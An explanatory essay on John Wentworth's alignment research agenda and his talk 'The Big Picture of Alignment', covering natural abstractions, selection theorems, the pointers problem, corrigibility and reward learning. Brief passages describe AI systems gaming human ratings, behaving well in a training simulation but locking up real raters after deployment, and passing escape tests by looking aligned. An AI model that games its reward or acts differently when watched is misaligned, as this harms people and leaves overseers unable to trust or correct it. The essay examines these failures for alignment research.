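# John Wentworth's talk "The Big Picture of Alignment" and his research agenda

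## The research plan behind the talk

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence that serves what people value, even when it becomes more capable than the people who built it. John Wentworth researches the theory of this problem and publishes mostly on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, under the name johnswentworth. In 2022 he posted a recorded talk in two parts, *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 1)* and *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 2)*. The first part treats alignment as a search for the few outcomes compatible with human values among a vast number that are not. The second covers how minds represent the world and what human values are about. The talk does not discuss when advanced AI will arrive. Wentworth called it "not-at-all polished" and admitted to rushing the early stretches of part two to leave time for abstraction, the central subject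 of his research. He had already explained why abstraction is central in a 2021 post, *The Plan*, written as a series of questions from an incredulous reader and his answers.

### Terms, and a gas in a box

A *search space* is the set of all candidate plans, programs or parameter settings for solving a problem. If the problem is to write a program that sorts lists, the search space might be every possible text file of a thousand characters, nearly all of them gibberish. A *bit* is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely candidates, so singling out one of $N$ candidates takes $\log_2 N$ bits, which is about ten for a thousand candidates and twenty for a million.

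A *world model* is a mind's or machine's internal representation of how its surroundings work. A *latent variable* is a quantity in a world model that explains observations but that nobody observes directly. For example, someone who hears drumming on the roof and sees a wet window infers rain, which is the latent variable.

A *natural abstraction* is a summary of part of the world that many different minds would come to use because of how the world is structured. Wentworth gave one reason to suspect that natural abstractions exist in a May 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. There are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to divide million-bit images into apples and non-apples, so a learner with no prior expectations would need around $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ labelled examples to find the right one. Babies need only one or two, so they must already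 have some sense of which groupings deserve a word, and the structure of the world is an obvious source of that sense.

His standard example is a gas in a sealed box, with molecules that behave like tiny billiard balls. Each position and velocity is a number with endless digits, and any real instrument reads only the first few. Every collision then multiplies the remaining error. Suppose each one makes the error ten times larger. An observer who measured to twelve digits loses track of the molecules after about twelve collisions, and one with an instrument a thousand times finer can track them for about three more. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain predictable. After a short time, the best forecast is the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, the standard statistical description of molecular motion, with those three numbers filled in. In *The Plan − 2025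 Update*, Wentworth stresses that this is true whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence. It is a property of the gas that these three numbers contain all the information still useful for prediction.

For nearly all functions with many inputs, not knowing a few of the inputs makes the output almost impossible to predict. *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator* illustrates this with a function that turns a million binary digits into a single digit, where a coin toss has settled the output for each possible string of digits. Someone who knows the whole function and all but 50 of the digits still faces $2^{50}$ possible strings. Very nearly half of those give a 1, so the forecast stays at almost exactly fifty-fifty. The total energy of a gas is one of the rare quantities that can still be predicted well when a few digits are unknown, and such quantities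 are the candidates for natural abstractions.

In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Martín Soto (2024) objected to Wentworth that the choice of summary depends on what the observer wants. Pressure is a useful idea for creatures that care about large-scale patterns, he argued, but would be no use to someone who cared about the exact position of one particle. Wentworth replied that even this person would fall back on pressure, temperature and volume when predicting the particle's later position from earlier data on the gas, so long as the two moments were not too close together. That seems right, but over one or two collisions the individual positions still help with the prediction, so whether a summary is natural depends on the time scale, even if it doesn't depend on the observer's goal.

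The larger conjecture, which Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, has three parts, as he explained to AXRP. Many kinds of mind under selection pressure will converge on roughly the same abstractions; these are for the most part the ones humans use; and they consist mainly of information that stays relevant at a distance. A gas illustrates the first and third claims about as cleanly as anything could. It offers little help with whether "tree" or "person" works like energy, and the research programme needs something of that kind to be true. (The mathematics he developed for the purpose comes later.)

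### What "fundamentally confused" means

The first step in *The Plan* is to sort out "our fundamental confusions about agency", meaning confusions about what it is for a system to pursue goals using some picture of its surroundings. The second is *ambitious value learning*, which means building an AI that learns human values correctly and optimises for them. Steps three and four are a joke about profit. Wentworth chose this target because it is the best case, and his later versions of the plan replace it with one chosen from the AI's own concepts.

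Wentworth uses "fundamental confusion" to mean the lack of a good frame. Researchers do not know which questions matter most, which approximations work, what they can safely ignore or how to divide the problem into parts. They can make up answers, but he sees strong arguments that most current answers will fail outside the cases that suggested them. An approximation that suits one class of neural networks may not suit the next architecture, let alone a bacterium. He contrasts this with satellite delivery, where engineers do not worry that their whole way of framing the task will fail when they launch a new satellite.

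The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards sugar. Its readings of the sugar gradient are very noisy at that scale, so it tracks the concentration over time, keeps swimming while the level rises, and tumbles into a random new direction when the level falls. Biologists describe this as gathering information, keeping an internal model and making decisions, but their working models are large systems of equations for the cell's chemistry. Wentworth told AXRP that nobody has a method for getting from such equations to a goal or a world model, and he thinks people face the same difficulty when they look at the numbers inside a neural network. One commenter under the post doubted that there is an answer to whether *E. coli* is an agent and, if so, what it wants, because vapour bubbles "maximising their volume" in boiling water may not differ in kind from a bacterium climbing a sugar gradient. If that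 is correct, agency is a way of describing systems rather than a property that a theory could discover.

His other central question is what kind of thing human values are. He calls this their "type signature", a programmer's term for what a function takes in and what it gives out. Theorists usually represent goals as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. But *Selection Theorems*, another of his 2021 posts, points out that they disagree even about the inputs, which are the outcomes of bets in some theories and states or whole histories of the world in others. It adds that human goals seem to concern latent variables in people's world models. One item on his list of open problems shows how basic he thinks the difficulty is. Even with unlimited computing power and a scan of a person's brain, body and surroundings that was accurate to the atom, nobody would know how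 to calculate what the person wants in a form that an automated optimiser could use.

### Why theory first, and why abstraction

The usual way to improve a technology is to build it, measure it and adjust. Wentworth objects that this requires knowing what to measure. He grants that proxy measures of alignment exist, but expects that improving on them will not bring anyone much closer to alignment itself, just as no reasonable amount of work on the range of gliders gets anyone to the Moon. He still wants engineering experiments, but as a way to learn, much as people first gained a decent understanding of semiconductors from failed attempts to build amplifiers. The glider analogy illustrates how iteration can fail, but doesn't show that it fails for alignment. Someone who thinks today's proxies track the real goal fairly well has no reason to accept Wentworth's conclusion.

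A second argument is about generality. Suppose researchers want to know why trained networks and evolved organisms are modular, meaning that they divide into parts that interact mostly within themselves. They could train many networks, score each for modularity and fit a curve. Wentworth expects the curve to work until somebody builds a network unlike those in the sample, whereas an explanation of why modularity arises would show where that explanation stops applying. He thinks the explanation should look roughly like a proof. One reader complained that this restated the claim without arguing for it. Wentworth answered that he needs arguments precise enough to show exactly when they hold, and structured enough that people can adapt them to new cases without starting again.

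Wentworth's plan is to understand abstraction first because so many other questions depend on it. To say that a network contains no hidden agents, one must know how to separate a subsystem from a larger whole, and physics doesn't define a boundary between an agent and its environment. Human values would be much easier to learn if we knew that they concern things like trees and trousers rather than arbitrary arrangements of quantum fields. Reading an AI's concepts requires translating them into human ones without losing anything important. Wentworth therefore wants a "thermometer of abstraction", a device that reliably measures which abstractions are present in a system and reports them in a standard form. Researchers could use it to measure whether a model has a concept of a tree. In 2021 he hoped to have efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, which engineers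 could then apply to interpretability, the study of what a trained network's internal parts represent and do.

Filan asked why agency should need a general theory of abstraction when physicists pinned down force and mass without one. Wentworth conceded that agency is probably a similarly clean concept, but defended his approach on grounds of speed. Claude Shannon, whom he considers a once-in-fifty-years genius, took ten years to formalise four or five concepts in information theory, which Wentworth thinks is too slow for alignment. A commenter on the plan raised what looks like a harder problem. Finding agents or abstractions inside an arbitrary system resembles the search problems for which computer scientists know no efficient general method, and an agent that benefits from staying hidden might make itself one of the hard cases.

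The next part of the plan is *selection theorems*, which are results about what internal structure evolution, training or markets tend to favour. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an explainer based on Wentworth's posts, gives the examples of an AI researcher who scraps some designs and keeps others, and of traders who thrive or go bankrupt. Wentworth's main idea is that real search processes find optima that are broad, meaning they fill a large share of the space of parameters or genomes, and robust, meaning they survive small changes in the environment. Informal arguments suggest that this favours modularity, compression of information, good generalisation and goal-directedness, but the formal versions mostly do not exist. Wentworth told AXRP that researchers lacked even a satisfactory definition of modularity and were using rough measures of how densely the parts of a network connect.

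A reviewer of *Selection Theorems* who posts as DragonGod called the programme the most promising line of research of its kind and compared it to complexity theory, which proves limits on algorithms regardless of the hardware that runs them. But DragonGod doubted that "agent" is the right unit to study. Large language models before any fine-tuning do not fit the traditional picture of an agent well, and theorems about agents alone might miss the systems that turn out to matter.

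### The contrast with MIRI

By 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, had pursued theoretical work on agency for years, and progress had been slow. Wentworth argued that he could go faster because MIRI had asked slightly the wrong questions in slightly the wrong ways. It had mostly asked how to design an AI with desirable properties, such as values that stay stable when the system rewrites itself. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* does present its subject as the problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would face. Wentworth wanted to understand agents in general, including cats and markets, partly because existing agents provide data for testing a theory.

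His example is the problem of tiling agents, which is to model agents that make copies of themselves, so that the copies "tile" the environment. To Wentworth this looks like a baseline model of evolution, because letting the copies vary slightly adds mutation and selection, which biologists can observe. MIRI instead set the problem up with formal proof systems that prove things about their successors. That setup suits an AI that must preserve its guarantees through self-modification, but not the study of bacteria. He added that MIRI was still the best organisation at this sort of work. He also thought it had moved closer to his own questions since *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper by MIRI's Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant on how to think about agents made of the same stuff as the world they reason about.

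Garrabrant disagreed in the comments. He said MIRI had been trying to understand agency in general all along, and he cited the proof systems as evidence. He argued that researchers interested in one particular type of agent would have rejected such an unrealistic model, whereas MIRI used it because they could prove things about it. Wentworth agreed that a general theory had always been in the background, but maintained that working it out had rarely been the main objective.

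Part of the difference concerned reflection, an agent's reasoning about itself. Garrabrant suggested that MIRI had concentrated on reflective agents. Wentworth agreed, and said he would have followed a path more like MIRI's if he had thought reflection was the bottleneck, but he expected it to become much easier once the rest was in place. Garrabrant also suggested that MIRI's lack of progress should count against Wentworth's hopes at least as much as if MIRI had worked on Wentworth's own problem for half as long. MIRI had averaged about four publicly visible researchers over a decade, so this meant about twenty researcher-years without a breakthrough, which Garrabrant did not consider a large update. The two ended by endorsing each other's research. In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, praised the ambition to solve the whole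 problem but found the technical ideas on natural abstractions unimpressive.

### The starting forecasts

Wentworth gave his plan a better than even chance of working in time, and said in the comments that a large part of this depended on other people's work. His median estimate, which he called a gut figure, was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, would arrive in 10 to 15 years, or roughly 2031 to 2036. His optimism also depended on his forecast that within about five years the field would go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap and a set of tools. He has since revised some of these numbers.

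Wentworth thought timelines hardly affected what he should do. He considered partial progress on the confusions more valuable than any alternative, so he thought it made sense to continue until AGI was 18 to 24 months away and then "slap something together" from the best understanding available. He estimated that this last step should take under a year, with the remaining time as margin. A commenter pointed out that the margin also has to cover adoption, since whoever builds the first AGI may never have heard of the solution or may not believe in it.

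## Part one of the talk: alignment as a search problem

The first half of the talk starts from general facts about large search spaces and brings in human values only later. Its early claims are about what a search tends to find when nobody has fully specified the answer.

### Why optimisation compresses

Wentworth opens by claiming that optimisation compresses information "by default". For example, in a system with 100 parameters, each either 0 or 1, a solution that needs particular values for 30 of them is present in $2^{70}$ settings, while one that needs particular values for 60 is present in $2^{40}$. A search that picks at random among all the settings that work is therefore $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times more likely to find the first solution. Each further parameter that a solution fixes halves the number of settings that contain it, so a random success probably keeps what it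 needs in few parameters. This compares only two solutions, though, and a billion different solutions of the second kind would even the odds.

A reader objected that nobody trains a network by drawing settings at random. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from a random setting and takes many small steps that each reduce the error on some training examples, so the result may depend on the path taken. The reader expected highly compressed settings to be hard to reach, because packing sixteen bits into one weight makes the output depend on that weight's last digit. Training would more likely find solutions that spread the computation redundantly across the network.

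Wentworth answered that information can be spread out and still be compressed. If the parameters can vary in many directions without harm, everything the network needs must lie in the remaining directions. For example, suppose a network stores one bit as the majority vote of three binary parameters. Four of the eight possible settings give the right answer, the same share as when a single parameter stores the bit, so the redundancy doesn't constrain the parameters any further.

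He also replied that training is "not actually very path-dependent in practice", and cited Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment until each fitted its training set $S$, and counted how often each function $f$ appeared, where a function is a pattern of labels on the test examples. They compared these frequencies with the chance of getting $f$ by drawing random parameters and keeping only the networks that fit:

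$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the chance that a random network computes $f$, and $P(S)$ is the chance that it fits the training set. The two agreed well for several kinds of network, on images, film reviews and ionosphere data. But Mingard and colleagues estimated $P_B$ with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, instead of sampling random networks. Every task also had just two possible labels.

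Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, did draw them, and the networks they found generalised worse than trained ones. This method takes a lot of computation. A random labelling matches $n$ two-way labels with probability $2^{-n}$, or about one in four billion for 32 examples, the most they used. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 examples by estimating how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm walks randomly through the settings, and each visit to a combination makes it less likely to return there. The estimate comes from how much the algorithm has lowered the chance of returning to each combination. For the smallest of their three networks, on handwritten digits, the test accuracies were as follows.

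| Training examples | Typical random setting that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap was smaller at 600 examples than at 30 for every network and dataset they tried, but it never closed, and in a few cases it widened again after 300. Their networks had two-valued weights and at most about 152,000 parameters. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified model in which a product of matrices stands in for a network's layers. It proves that random sampling ends up no better than ignoring the training data as the layers grow wider, but becomes perfect as the number of layers grows.

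So Wentworth's reply was too strong as a general claim. Random sampling is a fair first approximation to training in some settings and a poor one in others, particularly when data are scarce. These later experiments measure accuracy on new examples, so they are only indirect evidence about compression.

A reader raised the objection again, in a sharper form, under the 2025 update to *The Plan*, pointing out that SGD and evolution use information only from their immediate neighbourhood in the search space. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, such a method needs something like $e^{1000c}$ steps, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the algorithm. If it can learn the parts in useful chunks of at most 50, it needs about $e^{50c}$. With $c=0.1$, chosen only for illustration, these come to about $10^{43}$ and 150 steps. The reader had not worked this out rigorously,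 but the subset parity problem is a known extreme case. A network must learn whether a hidden subset of its inputs contains an odd or even number of 1s, and finding part of the subset brings no improvement, so SGD needs exponentially many steps. Compression may still describe which solutions are common, but a search method can fail to find a common solution if no gradual route leads to it.

### Resources without agents

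In AI safety, *instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek resources such as money. Wentworth gets a similar result in the talk by counting sequences of actions. In his example game, a player has 100 steps and at each step can take $1, do nothing, buy an apple or buy a banana. The stated goal is three apples, and the player may not finish with a negative balance. In most of the permitted sequences, the player takes the dollar far more often than they do nothing.

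A two-step version with fruit at $1 each, again only an illustration, is small enough to count by hand. Of the 16 possible sequences, 8 end with a balance of zero or more. Those 8 contain 16 actions, of which 8 are "take $1", 4 are "do nothing" and 4 are purchases. The count doesn't depend on what the player wants. With 100 steps at the same prices, the effect is weaker, with roughly 38% of actions being "take $1" and 26% "do nothing". More expensive fruit strengthens it.

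One reader noticed that the result doesn't depend on the apples. It comes from the rule against debt, which removes sequences that spend without earning. Wentworth agreed and described a resource in general as something whose amounts add up and which makes more actions possible when there is more of it.

Another reader thought this argument conflicted with the previous one. If training roughly samples a network's parameters, and this favours simple solutions, it does not sample action sequences uniformly. A network that learned the game would probably just alternate between taking a dollar and buying an apple. The reader thought this resembled DeepDream, a program that can fill a picture with dogs, more than it resembled power-seeking.

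Even this network takes a dollar on half its steps, because it has to pay for the apples. But it gathers only what it spends, whereas the usual worry is about systems that gather far more resources than they immediately need.

### Getting enough bits

Wentworth's central claim in the talk is that the main challenge of alignment is getting enough bits of information about human values to narrow a search space down to solutions compatible with them. He thinks it mostly doesn't matter whether the AI is a single dominant system, one of many competitors, a tool, or an oracle that only answers questions, because somebody or something still has to search the same space.

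Checking the results does not remove the difficulty, because solutions that only look right can outnumber those that are right. One reader gave the example of a randomly generated sorting program that might compile, pass its tests and look fine to a human, but print gibberish when the list contains a prime above 13. On this view, a bad AI system could also pass a test that runs it in a simulation to see whether it tries to escape.

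Rob Miles, who edited the video, asked during the talk how people ever accomplish anything if search spaces are so vast and real solutions so rare. When a commenter named Zack repeated the question, Wentworth said answering it would take at least an essay, and rephrased it as where humans get all their bits of search from. Readers suggested copying others, luck, and reusing old methods on new problems. One reader proposed that everyday problems are small when people describe them in natural abstractions, since a manager can instruct a team without specifying any muscle movements. For harder problems, the reader added, science allows many attempts, as when a drug company tests thousands of compounds.

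Feedback on partial success also makes a search much easier. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 100 tries. The talk's picture of rare, all-or-nothing solutions is therefore most worrying for problems that offer no such feedback and allow few attempts. The size of the search space doesn't tell us whether alignment is one of those problems.

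In a longer dispute, one commenter understood Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI to hold that the hardest part of alignment is getting an advanced AI to bring about any chosen final outcome, whether or not it involves human values. The commenter argued that information about values is plentiful, since a camera pointed at almost anything supplies some, but that people lack a way to aim the AI. Wentworth thought that getting the information and aiming the AI were the same problem. He argued that a bit is the ability to halve a search space, so anyone who cannot use the information to narrow the search doesn't have it.

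The commenter answered that information theory sets an upper limit on what a message can achieve but does not guarantee that the receiver can use it. For example, two people with an excellent telephone line but no common language still have a translation problem. Wentworth replied that Claude Shannon's formula measures the amount of information but not what the information is about. He wrote that getting enough bits is less of a difficulty than getting bits that are actually "about" human values, which is the pointers problem. He also agreed that if natural abstractions exist, people could specify some outcomes without referring to human values. This seems to concede much of the commenter's point, because a count of bits no longer measures how hard the problem is.

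### Values and what generates them

Wentworth next uses the size of the genome to estimate how complex human values are. The human genome has about three billion letters from an alphabet of four, so at two bits each it holds at most about 750 megabytes. That has to include both the values evolution built into people and the instructions for building the body. Wentworth sets aside genes that seem to be purely biological, such as those people share with plants. According to Zack's summary, the inborn part of human values that people cannot learn from their surroundings consists of at most tens or hundreds of things, each about as complex as a fuzzy face detector.

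Zack asked how this fits with the thesis, common in AI safety, that human values have no short description. Wentworth accepts the thesis, but his estimate covers the *generators* of human values, the inborn mechanisms that turn a great deal of experience into a person's values. A short program can produce a very complicated result from complicated input. If researchers worked out the generators, they could give them to an AI along with data like what a growing human receives. The AI should then be able to reconstruct human values to within the ordinary variation between people from similar environments.

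Several readers thought he was leaving out culture. Stone Age people had nearly the same genes as modern people but different values, and a child raised without any culture might not even become generally intelligent in the human way. Wentworth found this plausible but said it changed little, since culture is part of the environment and would reach the AI through the data. His answer keeps the estimate of the generators intact but leaves open which culture's data to use. One reader also asked how the AI would settle disagreements among the resulting values.

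One reader raised a different objection, that "mere biology" does shape values. Thyroid disorders alter mood, which changes what people say they want. People who saw ultraviolet light, felt no pain in their skin or passed through adolescence in two days would probably value different things. The upper limit still holds, because it covers the whole genome, but the objection weakens the case for the much smaller figure. It also makes the reconstruction harder, because a growing child's data come through a body. The same reader questioned whether the size of the generators matters much when an AI needs values in a form it can use for decisions, not as genes.

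Checking the result is also a problem. One reader argued that if most things that look right are wrong, then most AIs trained with what researchers believe are the generators could look aligned without being aligned. The reader's best hope was that the true generators would be simple enough for people to understand directly.

### Coherence, markets and pizza

The last part of the talk covers coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent that never wastes resources must act as if it maximised a utility function. The simplest example involves circular preferences. Someone who will pay a penny to swap mushroom pizza for anchovy, another to swap anchovy for pepperoni, and a third to swap pepperoni for mushroom ends up with the original pizza and three pennies fewer.

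In 2019 Wentworth argued that this rules out less than people think. An agent may have no preference between two options and keep whichever it has. Nobody can drain such an agent of money, yet it may have no utility function. He proposed to model it as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. His main example was a financial market, whose choices depend on how wealth is distributed inside it as well as on prices.

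Nate Soares gives a numerical case in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, his reconstruction of their debate. Alice and Bob own $p$ peppers and $m$ mushrooms each, and their utilities are

$$U_A=\log_{10}p+\tfrac12\log_{10}m,\qquad U_B=\tfrac12\log_{10}p+\log_{10}m.$$

At a price of three peppers per mushroom, Alice and Bob no longer want to trade once she has 1.5 times as many peppers as mushrooms and he has six times as many. An outsider offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice holds nearly all the wealth, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, she accepts. If Bob holds nearly all of it, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, he refuses. The prices are the same in both cases, so the outsider cannot use them to predict what the market will do.

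Soares replied that a market can still have preferences over who owns what. Wentworth answered that such a market would pass up certain gains. Suppose one offer takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, and a second gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although the two together would leave Alice two peppers richer and Bob no worse off. Soares countered that sensible traders would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each with one more pepper than they started with. Even without side payments, they could agree in advance. If a coin toss decides which of them gains a million dollars while the other loses one dollar, both do better by promising to accept either result.

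Wentworth called this a big update and accepted the argument for markets of highly intelligent agents. With his collaborator David Lorell, he developed it in a 2023 post, *Why Not Subagents?*, which retracts his 2019 claim that incomplete preferences need not cost an agent anything. John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a swap. Their utilities are:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
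| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any switch from mushroom pizza to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Both can gain by agreeing to lift their vetoes with certain probabilities. Suppose that lifting John's veto would turn mushroom into anchovy on 10 evenings in 100, and lifting David's would turn anchovy into pepperoni on 20. If John always lifts his veto and David lifts his half the time, they eat anchovy as often as before, but get pepperoni instead of mushroom on 10 evenings. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the pair can keep gaining from such contracts until they behave like a single utility maximiser.

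They presented this as a sketch and listed its weak points. The subagents plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and they must agree on which offers are likely. Readers added that contracts cost money, that private information can block a deal that would benefit everyone, and that some choices are irreversible. For example, if a rescue boat has room for only one of two castaways, the one who stays behind cannot collect on a promise later.

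The argument matters for AI safety because Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build an AI that lets people shut it down, which would fail if capable systems tended to complete their preferences. Thornley replied that the veto rule is only one way to act on incomplete preferences. An agent that looks ahead can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni and accept the first swap without settling how it ranks anchovy in general. An agent that doesn't look ahead never notices the loss, so it has no reason to change. Thornley granted that a designer or a training process might still complete such an agent's preferences. His reply limits the 2023 result considerably, since the pressure towards a utility function then has to come from whatever shapes the agent.

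The economics is also less settled than the talk's use of markets might suggest. Wentworth had said economists know that a market need not have a utility function, but a reader and a colleague searched the literature and found no proof general enough to establish this. A cash bounty didn't turn one up either. Wentworth concluded from Soares's argument that if real markets do pass up certain gains, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts.

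Wentworth's main remaining doubt is about minds that begin as collections of weak subagents. Such a mind might grow more intelligent without its parts ever becoming clever enough to strike these bargains. The pancreas and the thalamus, for example, don't negotiate with each other. If human values work like a market of this kind, he is not convinced that making each subagent more capable would be the right way to extend his own values.

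## From human values to an AI's own concepts

Someone who plants a tree wants the tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. Wentworth uses this example in *The Plan − 2023 Version* to explain the central problem in part two of his talk. "The tree" is a latent variable in the gardener's world model, because the gardener infers it from patches of green and brown and never sees most of its cells or roots. The *pointers problem* is to say what in the world, if anything, such a variable corresponds to, so that an AI could keep the tree healthy and not just make the gardener believe it is. In the outline of *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 2)*, Wentworth calls this "the single most important barrier to alignment".

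### Caring about things in a model

*The Pointers Problem*, his 2020 post, works through an idealised person with a world model over variables $X$ and a utility function $u$. This person picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$E[u(X)\mid do(a)],$$

the utility they expect, according to their own model, if they take that action. They want $u(X)$ itself to be high, but they only ever have the estimate. Some of the variables may also correspond to nothing. If a person values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do about it.

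People care about variables they never think about. Wentworth compares world models to programs to explain how a mind can contain such variables. A short program can describe a huge world if the same rule applies in many places. For example, one rule for how a house's temperature depends on its heating and its neighbours can describe the temperatures in a city of a million houses. The program stores the rule once and calculates a particular house's temperature only when a question requires it, which programmers call lazy evaluation. One of the houses could contain the computer that runs the program, so a model can describe a world that includes the model itself. A reader warned that results in computability theory, which show that no program can answer certain questions, might be an obstacle, especially with several agents.

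Suppose a person's utility is $u(X)=u_1(X_1)+u_2(X_2)$, where $X_1$ is a neighbour's happiness and $X_2$ is the happiness of a stranger whom none of the available actions affects. When the person compares two actions, the $u_2$ term cancels, so they never need to compute it. But because $u_2$ doesn't affect their choices, an AI that learns values only from behaviour can't recover it.

Asking people has its own problems. An AI might show someone pictures from possible worlds and ask for a ranking. The person might rank worlds lower if news reports there show mass graves, but overlook the killings in the others. The AI would then conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. It could instead ask for a ranking of its actions, but people would then have to foresee the consequences, and their world models may lack the necessary concepts. Premodern people's world models, for example,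 did not include genetic engineering.

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, found a related failure in systems that learn goals from human feedback. When the people giving feedback misunderstand how the environment works, standard methods can treat that false belief as a preference. A gardener who wrongly believes that salt is good for trees might praise a robot for salting them, and the robot would learn that the gardener likes salt.

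An AI that adopts a person's world model inherits its mistakes, but if the AI uses a different model, the variables the person cares about may not exist in it. Wentworth proposes that some latent variables track patterns that any good predictor would find. Even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives it information about other trees. If most of what people value consists of natural abstractions like this, a person and an AI can refer to the same thing despite having very different minds. This connects the pointers problem to abstraction, but the problem remains unsolved for values about things that don't exist, such as ghosts.

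### A change of target

The 2021 plan aimed at ambitious value learning. In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth kept this as the long-term goal but no longer treated it as the main target for early superhuman AI. He now wanted to find out which targets an AI's own concepts can express. His candidates were human values, corrigibility, "do what I mean" and imitation of humans.

*Corrigibility* is an AI's disposition to let its operators correct it and shut it down. Wentworth had mostly ignored it, partly because the usual lists of requirements looked to him like a miscellaneous set of tricks, and partly because MIRI's attempts to formalise it had clashed with expected utility maximisation. He also expected an AI with the right values to be fairly corrigible anyway, because people want an AI they can correct.

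Eliezer Yudkowsky reversed this last argument in conversation. If human values include corrigibility, then specifying human values also requires solving the mathematical difficulties of expressing corrigibility. Wentworth took this to mean that those difficulties are worth solving whatever the target. The argument is weaker if an AI can learn values from data without anyone writing them down, since it might then learn the corrigible part the same way.

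Wentworth went back to MIRI's results and found them unimpressive. The one real obstacle he saw was "fully updated deference", in which an AI that defers to people only because it is unsure what they want stops deferring once it has learned all it can. He also found an older argument by Yudkowsky that corrigibility might have a simple core. An AI that knows it makes mistakes would want any AI it builds to let it fix them. Aliens would want the same, so the concept might not depend on the details of human values. One commenter thought this was circular, because if corrigibility is not a natural concept, most AIs would give their successors values directly, leaving no examples to learn it from. Wentworth concluded only that corrigibility might be a real concept.

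Another commenter preferred "do what I mean" as the target, because it reduces alignment to translation. A person expresses a wish as a short instruction, and the AI has to work out the full meaning in its own world model. Every advanced mind needs to relate high-level descriptions to detailed ones, so the AI probably has suitable concepts already. Wentworth largely agreed but questioned how safe this target would be.

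In 2024 he and Lorell proposed in *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* that a corrigible system is one that people can usefully think of as a tool. People make plans with gaps, such as decorating a flat with paintings and working out later how to hang them. A good tool fills one kind of gap without disturbing the rest of the plan, and lets its user see what is happening and correct it. A screwdriver that shoots flames from its handle is not a good tool in a wooden house, because it could burn the house down. On this view, nobody could tell a corrigible AI to "solve alignment", because a tool cannot take on a task that its user is confused about. Wentworth and Lorell left open which patterns in the world people recognise as subproblems or side effects, which they would need to know to make the proposal provable or testable.

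Max Harms has gone further and proposed training an AI with corrigibility as its only goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he admitted that this would be extremely dangerous and said that practically nobody works on corrigibility full time.

### Why good concepts may not be enough

The simplest way to aim an AI at any of these targets is to reward it when people like what it does and fix problems as they appear. *Alignment By Default*, a post from 2020, estimates the chance that this works. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that networks trained to predict the world end up with a simple internal representation of human values, and a 10–20% chance that further training on human feedback would then make the AI pursue those values. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, and he settled on about 10%, or perhaps half that in the long run. He later raised the first figure to at least 85%, but explained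 that it applied to the things people care about, such as trees and other people. He was less sure that human values themselves are a natural abstraction.

He is pessimistic about the second step because human ratings contain errors that are regular enough for an AI to learn. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue with Eli Tyre, he describes a day at a theme park where queues take up 95% of the time but only 30% of the memories. Anyone who rates the day afterwards will give too little weight to the time spent in queues. An AI trained on such ratings may well have a concept of enjoyment, but it can also form a concept of how people produce ratings. Whenever enjoyment and ratings differ, it earns more reward by pursuing high ratings.

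Wentworth doesn't object to ratings merely because they are inexact. Let $V$ be what people want and $R$ the rating, and suppose that they never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\hat{x}$ is the outcome with the best rating and $x^*$ the one that is truly best, then

$$V(\hat{x})\ \ge\ R(\hat{x})-\varepsilon\ \ge\ R(x^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ V(x^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

Optimising the rating therefore gives a result at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than optimising what people want directly. The danger is that a strong optimiser may pick situations where the rating is far from what people want. Tyre answered that he once tried to maximise the number of pages he read per day and ended up reading lighter books, which seems like an ordinary situation. But his example still fits the bound, because page count is a poor approximation to useful reading once light books are an option.

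In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI could lock its raters into mechanical suits that make them press the thumbs-up button. If it gets this chance in a training simulation, it declines because the real raters outside would mark it down. Training reinforces that reasoning, which after deployment would lead it to lock up the real raters. The AI doesn't need a long-term scheme to do this, only an accurate model of how people rated it.

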